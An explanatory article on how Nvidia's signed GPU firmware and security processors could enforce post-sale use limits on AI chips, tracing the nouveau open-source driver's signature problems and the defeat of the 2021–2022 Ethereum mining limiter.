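# Nvidia's signed firmware and GPU security processors as a means of enforcing limits on use

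## What signed firmware is and what a use limit needs from it

Signed firmware is digitally signed software that runs on a device's own small processors. The device checks the signature before granting the code its privileges. Nvidia, the American company whose chips train and run much of the world's AI, has reserved some functions of its graphics processors for signed firmware since 2014. Customers own the chips they buy, but Nvidia decides which code may run in the chips' most privileged parts.

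That arrangement interests people who want use limits, which are restrictions on what a chip may do, where, or for whom, that still apply after the chip is sold. The United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips in October 2022, and smugglers were soon moving them anyway. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposed putting part of the enforcement on the chip itself, and pointed out that Apple already uses on-chip mechanisms to keep unauthorised applications off the iPhone.

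### The small processors inside a GPU

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a chip with thousands of simple arithmetic units that work in parallel. Engineers first built GPUs to draw images, but the design also suits AI arithmetic. The host computer controls the GPU through a driver, a program that runs on the computer's main processor and sends the GPU work. Firmware operates closer to the hardware than the driver does. *How Do You Protect Firmware from Attacks?* (2018), from the US standards agency NIST, defines firmware as software that gives low-level control of a device's hardware.

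Nvidia puts small processors on the GPU chip to run jobs that have to start before the driver loads or that should stay out of the host's reach. *Falcon (FAst Logic Controller)*, part of the Linux kernel's documentation for an open-source Nvidia driver, describes one family of them, the Falcon microcontrollers, which handle security, start-up and power management. Nvidia began moving from its own Falcon design to the open RISC-V processor design in 2016, and RISC-V International's *How NVIDIA Shipped One Billion RISC-V Cores In 2024* (2025) reports that the successors are now everywhere in its products. EDACafe (2024) reported that a single chip holds between 10 and 40 of them, for work including video decoding and resource allocation.

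These processors get their code from places an owner can reach. Some of it is in the VBIOS, firmware stored in a memory chip on the graphics card, and some comes with the driver as ordinary files. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) found that on the H100, a data-centre GPU, the driver unpacks the firmware into unprotected memory on the host computer, and the GPU copies it from there. Anyone with administrator rights on the host could edit the firmware before the GPU copies it, and the signature check is meant to keep the edited version from running.

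Such a check usually protects the owner. *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines*, a NIST draft (Regenscheid, 2017), lists GPUs among the devices whose firmware is highly privileged, and warns that a successful attack on such firmware could leave a machine inoperable until its manufacturer reprograms it. A use limit needs the same check to keep out the owner, who has physical access to the chip and as much time as they like.

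### What a signature proves

A digital signature uses a pair of matching keys, a private key that the signer keeps secret and a public key that anyone can have. Before signing, the signer runs the file through a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short number of fixed length. NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023) requires that nobody can feasibly find a file that matches a given hash, or two files with the same hash. In practice, changing one byte of the file gives a completely different hash.

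Small numbers show how the check works. Let Nvidia's public key be the pair 3233 and 17, and its private key the number 2753, and suppose that the hash of a firmware file comes out as 2790. Nvidia raises the hash to the power of the private key and keeps the remainder after dividing by 3233:

2790²⁷⁵³ mod 3233 = 65

The signature is 65, and Nvidia ships it with the file. The chip hashes the file for itself and gets 2790. Then it applies the public key to the signature:

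65¹⁷ mod 3233 = 2790

The two numbers match, so the chip runs the code. Suppose the owner then changes one byte of the file to remove a limit, and the hash becomes 1408. The old signature still gives 2790, so the chip rejects the code. To pass the check, the owner needs a new signature whose seventeenth power leaves a remainder of 1408, and there is no practical way to find one without the private key.

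With numbers this small, anyone can see that 3233 is 61 times 53 and work out the private key. Real keys rely on numbers too large to factor, and real schemes also pad the hash before signing it. On Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell data-centre chips, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot*, the driver sends a security processor the firmware's location, a 384-bit hash, a public key of about 3,000 bits and a signature. The processor starts the firmware only if the signature is valid.

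In that exchange the public key travels with the firmware, so an attacker could make a new pair of keys, sign altered code with the private key and supply the matching public key. The signature would then pass the check. NIST notes that verifiers in general need separate assurance of whose key they are using, since otherwise forging a signature is as easy as claiming a false identity. Chip makers usually provide this assurance by fixing the genuine public key, or a hash of it, permanently in the silicon.

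A valid signature proves that someone holding Nvidia's private key signed the firmware's exact bytes, but not that Nvidia meant to sign them. A thief could have copied the key, or an employee could have slipped in a modified version. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) lists both among the ways to defeat a firmware-based limit.

The signature also doesn't prove that the code is safe, since signed code can still contain mistakes. An old release with a known vulnerability keeps its valid signature permanently, so passing the signature check doesn't show that the code is current. Petrie warns that owners could exploit a single flawed release indefinitely on any chip that still accepts it. If Nvidia signs one version of its firmware with a use limit and another without, both will pass the check.

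### From one check to a chain of them

Code carries out the signature check, and an attacker who can rewrite that code doesn't need a key. Chip designers therefore start from a root of trust, the unchangeable code and keys in the chip on which every later check depends. In Nvidia's GPUs, the code is in a boot ROM, memory that nobody can alter after manufacture. Secure boot extends this trust to later code by having each start-up stage verify the signature of the next before running it. On the Ampere generation of 2020, the host's driver cannot skip the first round of these checks because, as the Linux kernel documentation's *FWSEC (Firmware Security)* explains, the GPU completes it before the driver loads.

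A fuse is a bit on the chip that can change only once. Manufacturers use fuses for keys, identities and version counters. Rollback protection uses such a counter to make the chip refuse firmware older than a set version, even if it is signed. But the counter protects nothing until somebody raises it, and an owner who never installs the new firmware may never raise it. The supply of fuses is also limited, which matters if a scheme uses one up each time it renews a permission. Petrie guesses that an AI chip might have tens or hundreds of unused fuses.

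Device identity is a secret key, different in every chip, that lets a GPU prove which chip it is. Gu and colleagues report that Nvidia burns this key into fuses when it manufactures the H100. Attestation builds on device identity. The chip produces a report of which firmware and settings it is running, signed with a key unique to that chip, and someone elsewhere can check the report against a list of approved values. Attestation only provides evidence, so a chip that reports the wrong firmware keeps computing unless something else stops it.

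### The five functions of a use limit

To enforce a rule that a particular chip may run only inside one country, somebody has to identify the chip, find out where it is, decide whether that place is allowed, and act if it is not. The system also has to resist tampering by an owner who wants to evade the rule.

Published schemes usually divide the work into fewer than five functions. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) sorts 20 proposed mechanisms into monitoring, verification and enforcement, while CNAS distinguishes verification from operating licences, permissions without which the chip stops working. The five-way division is more useful for judging what signed firmware contributes, because a chip can be very good at one function and useless for another.

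Identification is the most mature of them because of the fused keys. It has to be reliable, because an owner who could copy one chip's identity onto a thousand others could run them all with the permission given to one.

A chip can observe only some of what a use limit might depend on. The H100 has counters for arithmetic operations, memory accesses, traffic between chips and power, and one proposal is to adapt them for governance. Ansari rates this the cheapest way to meter computing but the weakest against a determined adversary, because the counters can be reached through firmware interfaces and Nvidia built them for debugging. Location is harder to measure from inside a chip. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that satellite positioning would need an antenna on the chip. No counter records who the user is or what the results are for.

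The decision about what a chip may do can be made away from the chip that enforces it. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) describes circuits that stop a chip when it lacks a valid licence. It leaves open who should grant the licences, but suggests domestic regulators or the parties to an international agreement. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) makes the same separation in a more ambitious design. It puts an extra processor beside the AI chip, inside a tamper-proof enclosure, where it can monitor the data going in and out and apply a set of rules. The chip's owner, a quorum of states, or someone in between could write those rules. The hardware would be the same in each case, so who writes them is a political choice that chip engineering can't settle.

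An order to switch off may never reach a smuggled chip in a shielded room with no internet connection, so Petrie's circuits are off by default. Each circuit has an allowance that starts at zero when the power comes on, goes up when a valid licence arrives, and falls by one with every operation the circuit authorises. At zero, the circuit blocks whatever part of the chip's work it controls, so the owner has to keep requesting licences to keep that part running.

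Signed firmware directly supplies part of the last function, resistance to tampering. It stops an owner from replacing the code that enforces a limit with code that doesn't. This matters because editing a file is the cheapest attack and the easiest to share with other owners. The signature check does much less against attacks on the hardware. A brief voltage disturbance or a laser pulse can make a processor skip an instruction, possibly the one that compares the hashes. An owner might also leave the firmware alone and feed it false readings.

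How much this matters depends on who owns the chips. CNAS says that commercial versions of these security features are not typically built to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says that licences built from firmware updates and secure boot on current chips are very unlikely to hold against states, although security cameras and other ways of revealing tampering may help where inspectors have access.

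Petrie proposes scattering thousands of independent circuits across the chip rather than relying on one check. Each would have fewer than 40,000 transistors, and an attacker would have to defeat most of them without breaking the logic they guard. Ten thousand would take up less than 1% of an H100. The circuits would have to be added when the chip is designed, so limits on chips already in use have to rely on firmware.

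### Five questions to ask of any use limit

Use limits that rest on the same signature check can still behave very differently. Five questions bring out the differences.

1. Who signs the code? On Nvidia's chips it is Nvidia, and a government that wants a limit in the firmware needs the company's cooperation or the power to compel it. A licensing scheme can add a second signer, with the manufacturer signing the firmware and a regulator signing the permissions.

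2. What is limited? It could be speed, a kind of calculation, a place or a total amount of computing. A limit on speed needs little observation, while a limit on purpose needs a great deal, and the firmware may have no way to get it.

3. What happens when a check fails? The chip might carry on with fewer functions, or stop until it receives valid code or a fresh licence. In the enclosure design by Petrie and colleagues, tampering could even trigger the permanent destruction of the chip. Severe responses deter attackers, but they also make every false alarm expensive for honest owners.

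4. Who can change the limit after sale? Whoever holds the signing key can write new rules, but the owner may decline to install them. Petrie and colleagues would close that gap by having the chip stop unless it received a firmware update at regular intervals, perhaps every three months. The same power that tightens a limit can loosen it, so an owner has reason to ask who will hold the key in five years' time.

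5. What has defeated it? A designer's list of threats covers the attacks that the designer thought of. The record of actual failures also takes in leaked keys, careless releases and customers who found it easier to go around the limit than through it.

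## Falcon signature checks and the nouveau driver, 2014 to 2022

Nvidia announced its signature requirement on 26 September 2014, in an email to the developers of nouveau, the community-written open-source Linux driver for its GPUs. Andy Ritger (2014) wrote on Nvidia's behalf in *NVIDIA Falcon Microprocessor Security* that some functions of Maxwell, then its newest generation of chips, would work only with Falcon firmware that Nvidia had signed. The list of restricted functions was short, but Ritger expected it to grow slowly in later generations.

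Users of Nvidia's own driver had no reason to notice the signature checks, because the driver came with signed firmware. Nouveau's developers used reverse engineering to work out how the hardware behaved and wrote their own Falcon firmware where they could, but they had no way to sign it. Peres (2014), one of those developers, replied to Ritger that they had been wondering only the day before which functions of the new chips would not work without a signature. Cards with those chips had gone on sale that month.

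Some Falcons handle context switching, which means saving one program's graphics work and loading another's so that several programs can share the GPU. Ben Skeggs of Red Hat, who maintained nouveau, asked whether anything would stop nouveau from running its own firmware on these Falcons, since they could touch almost nothing outside the graphics engine. Ritger knew of no such restriction and promised to check. Skeggs also asked whether nouveau might get "crippled" firmware. Ritger didn't foresee that, since Nvidia would do best to publish the same files it had already tested with its own driver, but both of his answers proved too optimistic.

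### Nvidia's reasons

Ritger gave no reason for the change except that it was "the direction the hardware is taking". A possible reason appears in a 2013 exchange on the same mailing list, *offer to help, DCB*, in which Kościelnicki, a nouveau developer, complained that Nvidia's firmware had serious security holes. The context-switching firmware let any user read or write any of the GPU's registers, the small storage slots through which software controls hardware. The video-decoding firmware accepted physical memory addresses, including addresses in the computer's main memory. A program that was only supposed to submit graphics work could have used either hole to take over the machine.

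Andy Ritger took the complaint to the responsible groups inside Nvidia and withdrew an earlier suggestion that nouveau should use the company's firmware. Ritger wrote that Nvidia was trying to take security more seriously. Signatures wouldn't have closed these holes, because the faulty firmware was Nvidia's own and the company could have signed it. But Maxwell also stopped unsigned firmware on some Falcons from reaching physical memory, which addresses the same danger when the firmware comes from somebody else. Ritger didn't connect this restriction to the complaint in the 2014 messages, so the link is an inference.

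Journalists gave counterfeiting as another reason. PC Perspective's *NVIDIA gives Nouveau the boot again* (2015) reported that Nvidia wanted to stop people from altering slower cards to look like new Maxwell ones. CIO's *Why Nvidia graphics cards are the worst for open-source* listed Nvidia's aims as better security and fewer counterfeit cards. Ritger's messages don't mention counterfeits, but the fraud was already familiar. Commenters under Slashdot's *NVIDIA Begins Requiring Signed GPU Firmware Images* described sellers who rewrote the firmware of a cheap GT 440 so that it identified itself as a GTX 660. Some commenters suspected that Nvidia also wanted to protect its prices. Chip makers switch off the bad sections of partly faulty chips and sell them as cheaper models, and a buyer who can rewrite the firmware may be able to switch those sections back on.

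Counterfeiting is a good reason to lock the VBIOS, which stays on the card when somebody resells it, but a poor reason to lock the context-switching firmware, which the driver loads each time the computer starts and which a fraudster can't ship with the card. Security doesn't fully explain the restrictions either. In 2015, CIO reported that Skeggs had spent a lot of time looking for a way to do context switching without signed firmware, and had concluded that the restrictions went beyond what was needed to protect the host computer.

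### Three levels of privilege

A Falcon has separate memories for instructions and data. According to the Linux kernel documentation, a small copying engine fills them from main memory or video memory, and a protection unit controls which outside memory the engine can reach. The driver resets the Falcon, loads the firmware and starts the processor. On GPUs before Maxwell, the driver could run anyone's firmware with full privileges this way.

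Since Maxwell, a Falcon's powers have depended on the mode it is running in. Alexandre Courbot, an Nvidia engineer who wrote the part of nouveau that loads signed firmware, described the modes in a comment in nouveau's source code (Courbot 2016, *drm/nouveau/secboot/gm200*).

Non-secure mode is for unsigned code. It works much as Falcons did before Maxwell, but with some registers and some kinds of memory access blocked.

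Code running in heavy-secure mode, the most powerful mode, can reach almost everything on the chip. To enter it, the driver marks a block of the Falcon's instruction memory as secure, writes the signature into a register and starts the processor. The hardware checks the signature before it grants the privileges. From then on, the host computer can't read or change anything inside the Falcon. A use limit would need this property to stop an owner with complete control of the host from watching the limiting code run or changing it.

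Light-secure mode lies between the two. The host can read some of the Falcon's state, which helps with debugging. Only heavy-secure code can put a Falcon into this mode.

On Ampere and earlier designs, the root of trust is the Falcon's boot ROM, which verifies heavy-secure code. That code then verifies everything below it.

That leaves a gap between checking and running. Firmware files wait in ordinary memory, where the owner could let the chip check a genuine file and then swap in an altered one before the Falcon ran it. Nvidia closes the gap with a write-protected region, a part of memory that only the secure Falcon can write to. On a Maxwell graphics card the process goes like this:

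1. The driver packs the light-secure firmware files, with their signatures and small loading programs, into one bundle in video memory.

2. It prepares a second, heavy-secure file, whose job is to check and load the first bundle.

3. It starts this loader on a Falcon that can run in heavy-secure mode, usually the power management unit (PMU). Once the hardware has accepted the loader's signature, the loader write-protects the memory around the bundle.

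4. The loader checks the signature on each piece of firmware in the bundle. Where the signature is valid, it switches the Falcon that will run that firmware into light-secure mode.

5. The driver can now start those Falcons. None of them stays in heavy-secure mode.

The loader protects the bundle before it checks the signatures, so the owner has no chance to swap the files in between.

A failed check leaves the graphics engine idle but does not destroy the card or lock it permanently, and the owner can try again with a valid file. In Courbot's code, nouveau waits up to a tenth of a second for the loader to finish and then looks for an error number. If it finds one, it reports that the secure start-up failed and stops trying to start the Falcons.

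### What unsigned firmware can still do

Unsigned code still runs on a Maxwell Falcon. According to Courbot, it can do what Falcon code did before Maxwell, except that certain registers may be unreadable, unwritable or both, and certain Falcons may have no access to physical memory. The source code of a newer open-source driver, in a copy hosted by Google, similarly describes non-secure mode as running unsigned code "without privileges".

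How much an owner loses depends on which registers are closed. In 2014, an anonymous Slashdot commenter who had read the first restrictions thought they mostly covered things that could wreck a card, such as rewriting its flash memory, blowing its fuses or interfering with its temperature sensors. The commenter found this reasonable and would object only if Nvidia began to cripple useful features.

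The restrictions soon reached useful features. In September 2015, *Status Report* (Courbot and Peres, 2015) listed two kinds of firmware that needed a signature on the second wave of Maxwell chips, sold as the GTX 900 series. One was the main context-switching firmware, which Skeggs had asked about and which the graphics engine needed to accelerate anything. The other was the PMU firmware, without which nouveau had no practical way to raise the card's clock speed.

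Nouveau needed no signature because it runs on the computer's main processor, and it could still control the parts of the GPU that did not require signed firmware. From December 2014 it could set the screen resolution on a GTX 900 card and show a picture, but the main processor had to draw it. Without signed firmware, the card could do little more than drive a monitor.

### How an Ampere card starts

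By the Ampere generation of 2020, Nvidia had built a longer chain on the same principles. The kernel documentation, which is based on publicly available sources, describes this chain for one Ampere chip, the GA102.

When the GPU powers on, code in its boot ROM reads the VBIOS. The Linux kernel documentation's *VBIOS* describes it as a series of separate images. One follows the old PC format, and another lets the computer draw on the screen before its operating system starts. Two more hold firmware for the Falcons, though *VBIOS* says it is unclear why there are two.

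The second of these contains FWSEC, the heavy-secure program that begins the chain. Its signatures are 384 bytes long. FWSEC runs on the GPU System Processor (GSP), where it verifies and loads the firmware for other processors on the chip. The PMU, for example, receives a light-secure program that initialises the device. FWSEC also clears the video memory so that error correction can work. On consumer cards it clears part of the memory at first and the rest in the background.

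When the driver loads, it finds FWSEC in the VBIOS and runs it on the GSP again, this time with a command that marks off a write-protected region in video memory and fills it with data for power management. According to the Linux kernel documentation, only heavy-secure code can access the region after that. Neither the host nor light-secure code can create it.

The driver then loads a program named Booter onto SEC2, a Falcon that serves as the GPU's security engine. SEC2's boot ROM verifies Booter's signature and runs Booter in heavy-secure mode. Booter verifies GSP-RM, the large closed program that manages the GPU's resources, and starts it on the GSP in light-secure mode.

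The last step, once Booter has finished with SEC2, is to load a light-secure program onto that processor for everyday work. The host isn't allowed to load light-secure code. GSP-RM, Nvidia's main management program, is itself only light-secure, so it can't promote another processor. Nvidia's solution is to have the GSP interrupt GSP-RM, briefly run heavy-secure code that loads SEC2's program, and then return to GSP-RM.

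In this sequence, the owner's driver finds the files, copies them and starts the stages in order. If it left a stage out, the GPU would never finish starting, and it can't change what any stage does. Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips keep the same principle but replace SEC2, Booter and the second run of FWSEC with a single exchange with a dedicated security processor.

### The wait for signed files

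Nvidia released the first Maxwell chip, the GM107 in the GTX 750, in February 2014, and it still accepted unsigned firmware. According to Courbot and Peres, nouveau had basic 2D and 3D acceleration for the chip within a month, using firmware from Nvidia, and an open-source version replaced that firmware in April 2015.

The GM204, released in September 2014 and used in the GTX 970 and 980, belongs to the same generation but requires signatures. By December, Nouveau could display a picture with it. A year after the chip's release, Courbot and Peres wrote that work on it had stalled until Nvidia provided signed files.

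Nothing in their account suggests that Nvidia had decided to shut nouveau out, although for the owner of a GTX 980 the slow release had the same effect as a refusal. The company had promised the files and was writing the code to load them. It also had to put the firmware into a suitable format and keep its interface stable, as the Linux kernel requires. Nvidia's engineers had always updated firmware and driver together, so neither had to work with an older version of the other. Ritger had warned of this problem in the first message.

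The loading code was ready by January 2016, when Courbot posted it as a series of patches, *nouveau* (Courbot, 2016), with more than 2,100 new lines. It could start the graphics engine on every chip in the GTX 900 family if somebody supplied the firmware. Signed files existed for a related mobile chip, but not yet for desktop cards. Nvidia had shipped the mobile files with its Shield TV box and Google had shipped them with its Pixel C tablet, and developers could use them on one of Nvidia's development boards.

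Nvidia released the desktop files in February 2016. Phoronix, a news site that tests hardware under Linux, reported in *Nouveau Developers Already Got 3D Games Running On Maxwell GPUs* that Skeggs had Xonotic, a first-person shooter, running in less than 24 hours. Linux Journal's *NVIDIA Releases New Blobs* said the wait had lasted 18 months and that the files were free to distribute but still closed-source. The quick result is strong evidence that the missing files had been the main obstacle, since the cards had not changed and the developers had already written most of the software.

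These files differed slightly from the ones Ritger had described in 2014. Nvidia had built the heavy-secure loader specially for nouveau, and it would load only the graphics firmware, not PMU firmware, even if that had a valid signature. Nvidia hoped to move nouveau to the same firmware as its own driver eventually, but in the meantime Skeggs's worry about a cut-down version had partly come true.

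The next generation, Pascal, went through the same sequence. In mid-2016 Nvidia published 15 signed files for the GP100, a data-centre chip, as Phoronix reported in *NVIDIA Provides A Surprise For Pascal GPU Owners Wanting Open-Source*. The largest was 20,955 bytes. The files didn't cover Nvidia's gaming cards. Buyers of a GTX 1060 or 1080 who used nouveau had display output but no acceleration until 2017, when Nvidia released the signed firmware for those cards, as Phoronix reported in *Trying Out Nouveau's Accelerated Pascal Support With DRM-Next, Mesa 17.2-dev*.

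Support for the Turing generation of 2018 was also delayed. In a note on a change to nouveau's code, Skeggs (2020) warned that the driver would fail to load on one family of Turing boards without updated firmware, and would fail completely on another because Nvidia hadn't yet released firmware for it.

### Cards left at their start-up clocks

The signed graphics firmware gave nouveau 3D acceleration, but not at full speed. A GPU starts at a low clock speed, and the driver is supposed to raise it when there is work to do (reclocking). Nouveau couldn't do this on the GTX 900 and GTX 10 series, so the cards stayed at the speed the VBIOS set at start-up.

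Nouveau lacked signed firmware for the PMU. Courbot's patches worked around this by using the PMU only to run the secure loader and repeating the whole secure start-up whenever nouveau needed to restart the graphics Falcons. Courbot called this a temporary measure to be used until Nvidia released the PMU firmware, which might or might not happen together with the graphics files. Nvidia did not release them together, and in 2017 Phoronix still thought a full solution might depend on whether Nvidia ever released the PMU firmware.

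Michael Larabel, who runs Phoronix, measured the difference in performance between the two drivers. In March 2016, he ran four cards on the same computer for *Nouveau GTX 900 Linux 4.6 Testing*, first with nouveau and then with Nvidia's driver. A year later, he did the same with the next generation of cards for *GTX 1000 Series Nouveau Pascal*. The table gives some of the results in frames per second, all at a resolution of 1920 by 1080.

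| Card | Test | nouveau | Nvidia's driver | Nvidia's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTX 950 | Unigine Valley | 4.72 | 54.06 | 11.5 times |
| GTX 980 | Unigine Valley | 9.56 | 94.00 | 9.8 times |
| GTX 980 Ti | Unigine Valley | 13.38 | 108.40 | 8.1 times |
| GTX 980 | Team Fortress 2 | 47.22 | 111.82 | 2.4 times |
| GTX 1050 | Counter-Strike: Global Offensive | 10.98 | 200.28 | 18.2 times |
| GTX 1080 | Counter-Strike: Global Offensive | 31.66 | 294.78 | 9.3 times |
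| GTX 1080 | Portal | 56.33 | 1,117.08 | 19.8 times |

The small gap between the drivers in Team Fortress 2 understates the loss. With Nvidia's driver, all four cards in the 2016 test scored between 110 and 113 frames per second, so something other than the GPU must have been limiting them. The faster cards levelled off in a similar way in Counter-Strike, near 294. Comparing different cards gives a better idea of the loss. In every 2016 test, the slowest card, the GTX 950, did better with Nvidia's driver than the fastest, the GTX 980 Ti, did with nouveau. In Unigine Valley it was four times as fast.

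Clock speed can't account for all of this. Larabel was comparing two complete sets of software, and Nvidia's has had far more engineers working on it and probably also translates games into GPU instructions more efficiently. Separating the two effects would require running nouveau on the same card at both low and full clocks, which was impossible on these cards. In the 2017 tests, the GTX 1070 slightly outran the more powerful GTX 1080 under nouveau in three of the four games that Larabel ran on both, a hint that the start-up clocks mattered more than the size of the chip.

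Older cards didn't have the problem. The GTX 600 and most of the GTX 700 series belonged to the Kepler generation, which needed no signatures, and nouveau could reclock them, though not conveniently. Owners had to start the computer with a special setting and then write the speed they wanted into a system file, according to Phoronix's *NVIDIA vs. Nouveau Linux Driver Performance With Extra Kepler Re-Clocking Patches*. In Phoronix's *Nouveau Open-Source NVIDIA Tests On Linux 4.8, Mesa 12.1-dev*, every Kepler card tested reached its highest standard performance level, but not the boost speeds above it.

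Older Nvidia cards therefore remained the best choice for an open-source driver. In 2017, Phoronix's *Nouveau Re-Clocked With DRM-Next Linux 4.12* still recommended the GTX 600 and 700 series to nouveau users, or the GTX 750, the last of Nvidia's GPUs to work without signed firmware. Nouveau regained reclocking only on Turing and later cards, through the GSP firmware that Nvidia began to publish for Linux in 2022.

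### Disabling a function by withholding a signature

For years, fast Nvidia graphics cards ran slowly with an open-source driver because Nvidia had designed the chips to block unsigned code from certain functions and didn't publish a signed file. Nvidia could limit the cards this way without sending them a command or having any connection to them. Petrie's proposed off-switches also rely on blocking functions by default.

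The comparison has limits, because Nvidia's own driver was a free download and ran the same cards at full speed. The signatures restricted only the choice of software. To deny owners the function altogether, Nvidia would also have had to withhold its own driver's firmware before the cards went on sale, because people who already have copies of a signed file can go on using it.

Nvidia also couldn't have used these signatures to favour one owner over another. In Courbot's code, the record that accompanies each light-secure file holds a signature for production chips, another for debugging chips, and a number for the type of Falcon that will run the code. It has no field for a serial number or an expiry date. When Nvidia published the files for the GM204, it permanently unlocked every GM204. A government could use this kind of control to withhold a function from an entire model of chip, but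 to license one data centre and refuse another, it would have to add some way for the firmware to tell the chips apart.

The episode also shows how much a GPU's owner depends on the signer to release signed firmware. Releasing it for a driver that few of its customers used was a low priority for Nvidia, which seems to have had no plan to slow down nouveau's users. AMD and Intel also supplied closed firmware for their GPUs, as Phoronix pointed out in 2016, and PC Perspective credited AMD with updating its files fairly often. A regulator that relied on a manufacturer's signatures would need assurance that the manufacturer would keep producing them for lawful users.

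It is harder to say how strong the signature checks were. Skeggs knew the hardware as well as almost anyone outside Nvidia and found no way around them, which suggests that they were at least not easy to break. But few people had much reason to try, because anyone who wanted a faster card could install Nvidia's driver in a few minutes. The owner of a restricted AI chip worth tens of thousands of dollars would have a far better reason, and might have no alternative driver.

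In 2014 Ritger told Skeggs that nouveau's developers would find any holes in the signature scheme. In 2023 hobbyists defeated the signature lock on the VBIOS of Nvidia's gaming cards up to and including the Turing generation of 2018.

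## The cryptocurrency mining limiter of 2021 and 2022

In February 2021 Nvidia began selling a graphics card that ran at about half speed when its owner used it to mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum. The mining limiter was a deliberate limit on use, whereas Nouveau's users had lost speed because Nvidia had not published a file. The limiter also tested Nvidia's enforcement mechanisms against customers who could make money by getting around them.

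Until 2022, computers earned new Ethereum coins by mining, which meant running a hash function on one input after another until a result fell below a set target. A miner's income depended on the hash rate, the number of attempts per second, usually counted in millions (megahashes per second, or MH/s). GPUs were good at this, and miners bought so many that gamers struggled to find any. Wuebbling (2021) announced Nvidia's response on 18 February in *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine*. The new GeForce RTX 3060 would go on sale a week later with its Ethereum hash rate cut by around 50%, and miners could buy a separate line of cards without display outputs.

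### How the limiter worked

Nvidia first claimed that nobody could hack the software to remove the limiter. It soon said more specifically that owners could not remove the limiter from the driver because of a "secure handshake between the driver, the RTX 3060 silicon, and the BIOS", meaning the VBIOS. PC Gamer's *Nvidia says its cryptocurrency mining limiter 'cannot be hacked'* printed this statement in full.

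Nvidia did not explain what the handshake involved. In *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle*, an article for the hardware site AnandTech, Smith (2021) wrote that the handshake relied on signature checks on the VBIOS and the driver. The driver seems to have detected Ethereum mining, while the checks kept owners from substituting an altered driver.

Nvidia also said little about how the driver recognized mining. Wuebbling wrote only that it looked for "specific attributes" of Ethereum's mining algorithm. Smith's *NVIDIA To Extend Ethereum Throttle to GeForce RTX 3080, 3070, & 3060* (2021) identifies the algorithm's demands on memory as the likely attributes. Unlike games and most other programs, Ethereum mining reads from unpredictable places in memory almost constantly, and its speed depends on how fast the memory delivers the data.

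The driver also looked for signs of a mining rig by checking whether the card had only a narrow connection to the computer and whether it had a monitor attached, according to Smith's *NVIDIA Updates GeForce RTX 3060 Ethereum Throttle* (2021). Miners often connect many cards to one computer, where each card gets a narrow, slow connection and most have no monitor.

### From launch to defeat

The limit lasted less than a month. In the second week of March, Nvidia released driver 470.05 to developers and to people testing early versions of Windows. Two German hardware sites, HardwareLuxx and ComputerBase, found that it let the RTX 3060 mine Ethereum at full speed. According to Notebookcheck, one owner reported a steady 46 MH/s for six hours, although the limiter normally took effect within minutes. Nvidia said that the driver "inadvertently included code used for internal development" and withdrew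 it. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Confirms GeForce RTX 3060 ETH Mining Limiter Was Accidentally Deactivated* reported that other websites were offering copies by then.

Nvidia released a corrected driver, 466.27, on 29 April and stated in the release note that RTX 3060 cards shipped from mid-May would require it. In a test reported by TechPowerUp, the revised card mined slowly from the start, whereas the first version had begun at 40 MH/s and then dropped.

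In late May, Nvidia extended the limit to newly made RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti cards. These models had first been sold without a limit, so the new cards' boxes carried the label "Lite Hash Rate", or LHR. Wuebbling promised in *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers* that cards already purchased would keep their full speed.

The improved limiter worked at first. In June, Tom's Hardware's *GeForce RTX 3070 Ti Crypto Mining* tested it on another new card, and the hash rate halved as soon as Ethereum mining began. On 15 August, TechPowerUp's *NBMiner Update Restores up to 70% Mining Performance of NVIDIA LHR GPUs* (2021) reported that a new version of one mining program could reach 68% to 70% of the full rate. Miners later used the full capacity of cards with the limiter by mining two currencies at once.

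On 7 May 2022, NiceHash, which makes mining software, announced that it had completely removed the limit on Ethereum alone, The Cryptonomist (2022) reported. An independent test of an RTX 3080 Ti confirmed this, according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia's GPU mining limiter has been fully unlocked*, though a couple of RTX 3060 owners saw no improvement. The first release didn't work on the RTX 3050 or the 12-gigabyte RTX 3080, which had a third version of the limiter. NiceHash soon unlocked 90% of those cards' mining performance, according to Tom's Hardware's *NiceHash Announces 90% LHRv3 Unlock for RTX 3050 and 3080 12GB* (2022).

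Nvidia itself appears to have switched the limiter off in October 2022, after Ethereum stopped using mining. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Removes Hashrate Limiter for RTX 30-series LHR GPUs* (2022) based this on one owner's test of driver 522.25 and noted that the release notes did not mention the change.

The table gives the Ethereum hash rates that testers and owners measured at each stage.

| Stage | Card | MH/s | Reported by |
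|---|---|---|---|
| Original limiter, early 2021 | RTX 3060 | 25 | Notebookcheck |
| Driver 470.05, March 2021 | RTX 3060 | 45 to 50 | Notebookcheck |
| Revised card, from May 2021 | RTX 3060 | about 21 | TechPowerUp |
| Improved limiter, June 2021 | RTX 3070 Ti | about 40, down from 80 | Tom's Hardware |
| Partial workarounds, before May 2022 | RTX 3080 Ti | 85 to 88 | PC Gamer |
| NiceHash's full unlock, May 2022 | RTX 3080 Ti | 117 | PC Gamer |
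| Nvidia's driver 522.25, October 2022 | RTX 3080 Ti | 112 | TechPowerUp |

### A genuine driver without the limit

Miners could bypass the limiter in March 2021 without breaking a signature, because Nvidia had written and signed driver 470.05 and the cards correctly accepted it. The limiter therefore depended on Nvidia never releasing a driver without it. Nvidia maintains several series of drivers at once, for Windows and Linux, and an omission in any of them was enough to defeat the limiter. Smith called Nvidia's own driver team the weakest link. The mistake was also harder to repair than an ordinary security flaw, because the owner of a vulnerable computer usually wants the correction, while miners wanted to keep the faulty driver.

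Nvidia's engineers presumably needed a version without the mining limit for their own tests. If that version had worked only on debugging chips, which have their own signatures for Falcon firmware, its release would have done no harm. Restricting a driver this way would be harder, because most of it runs on the host computer.

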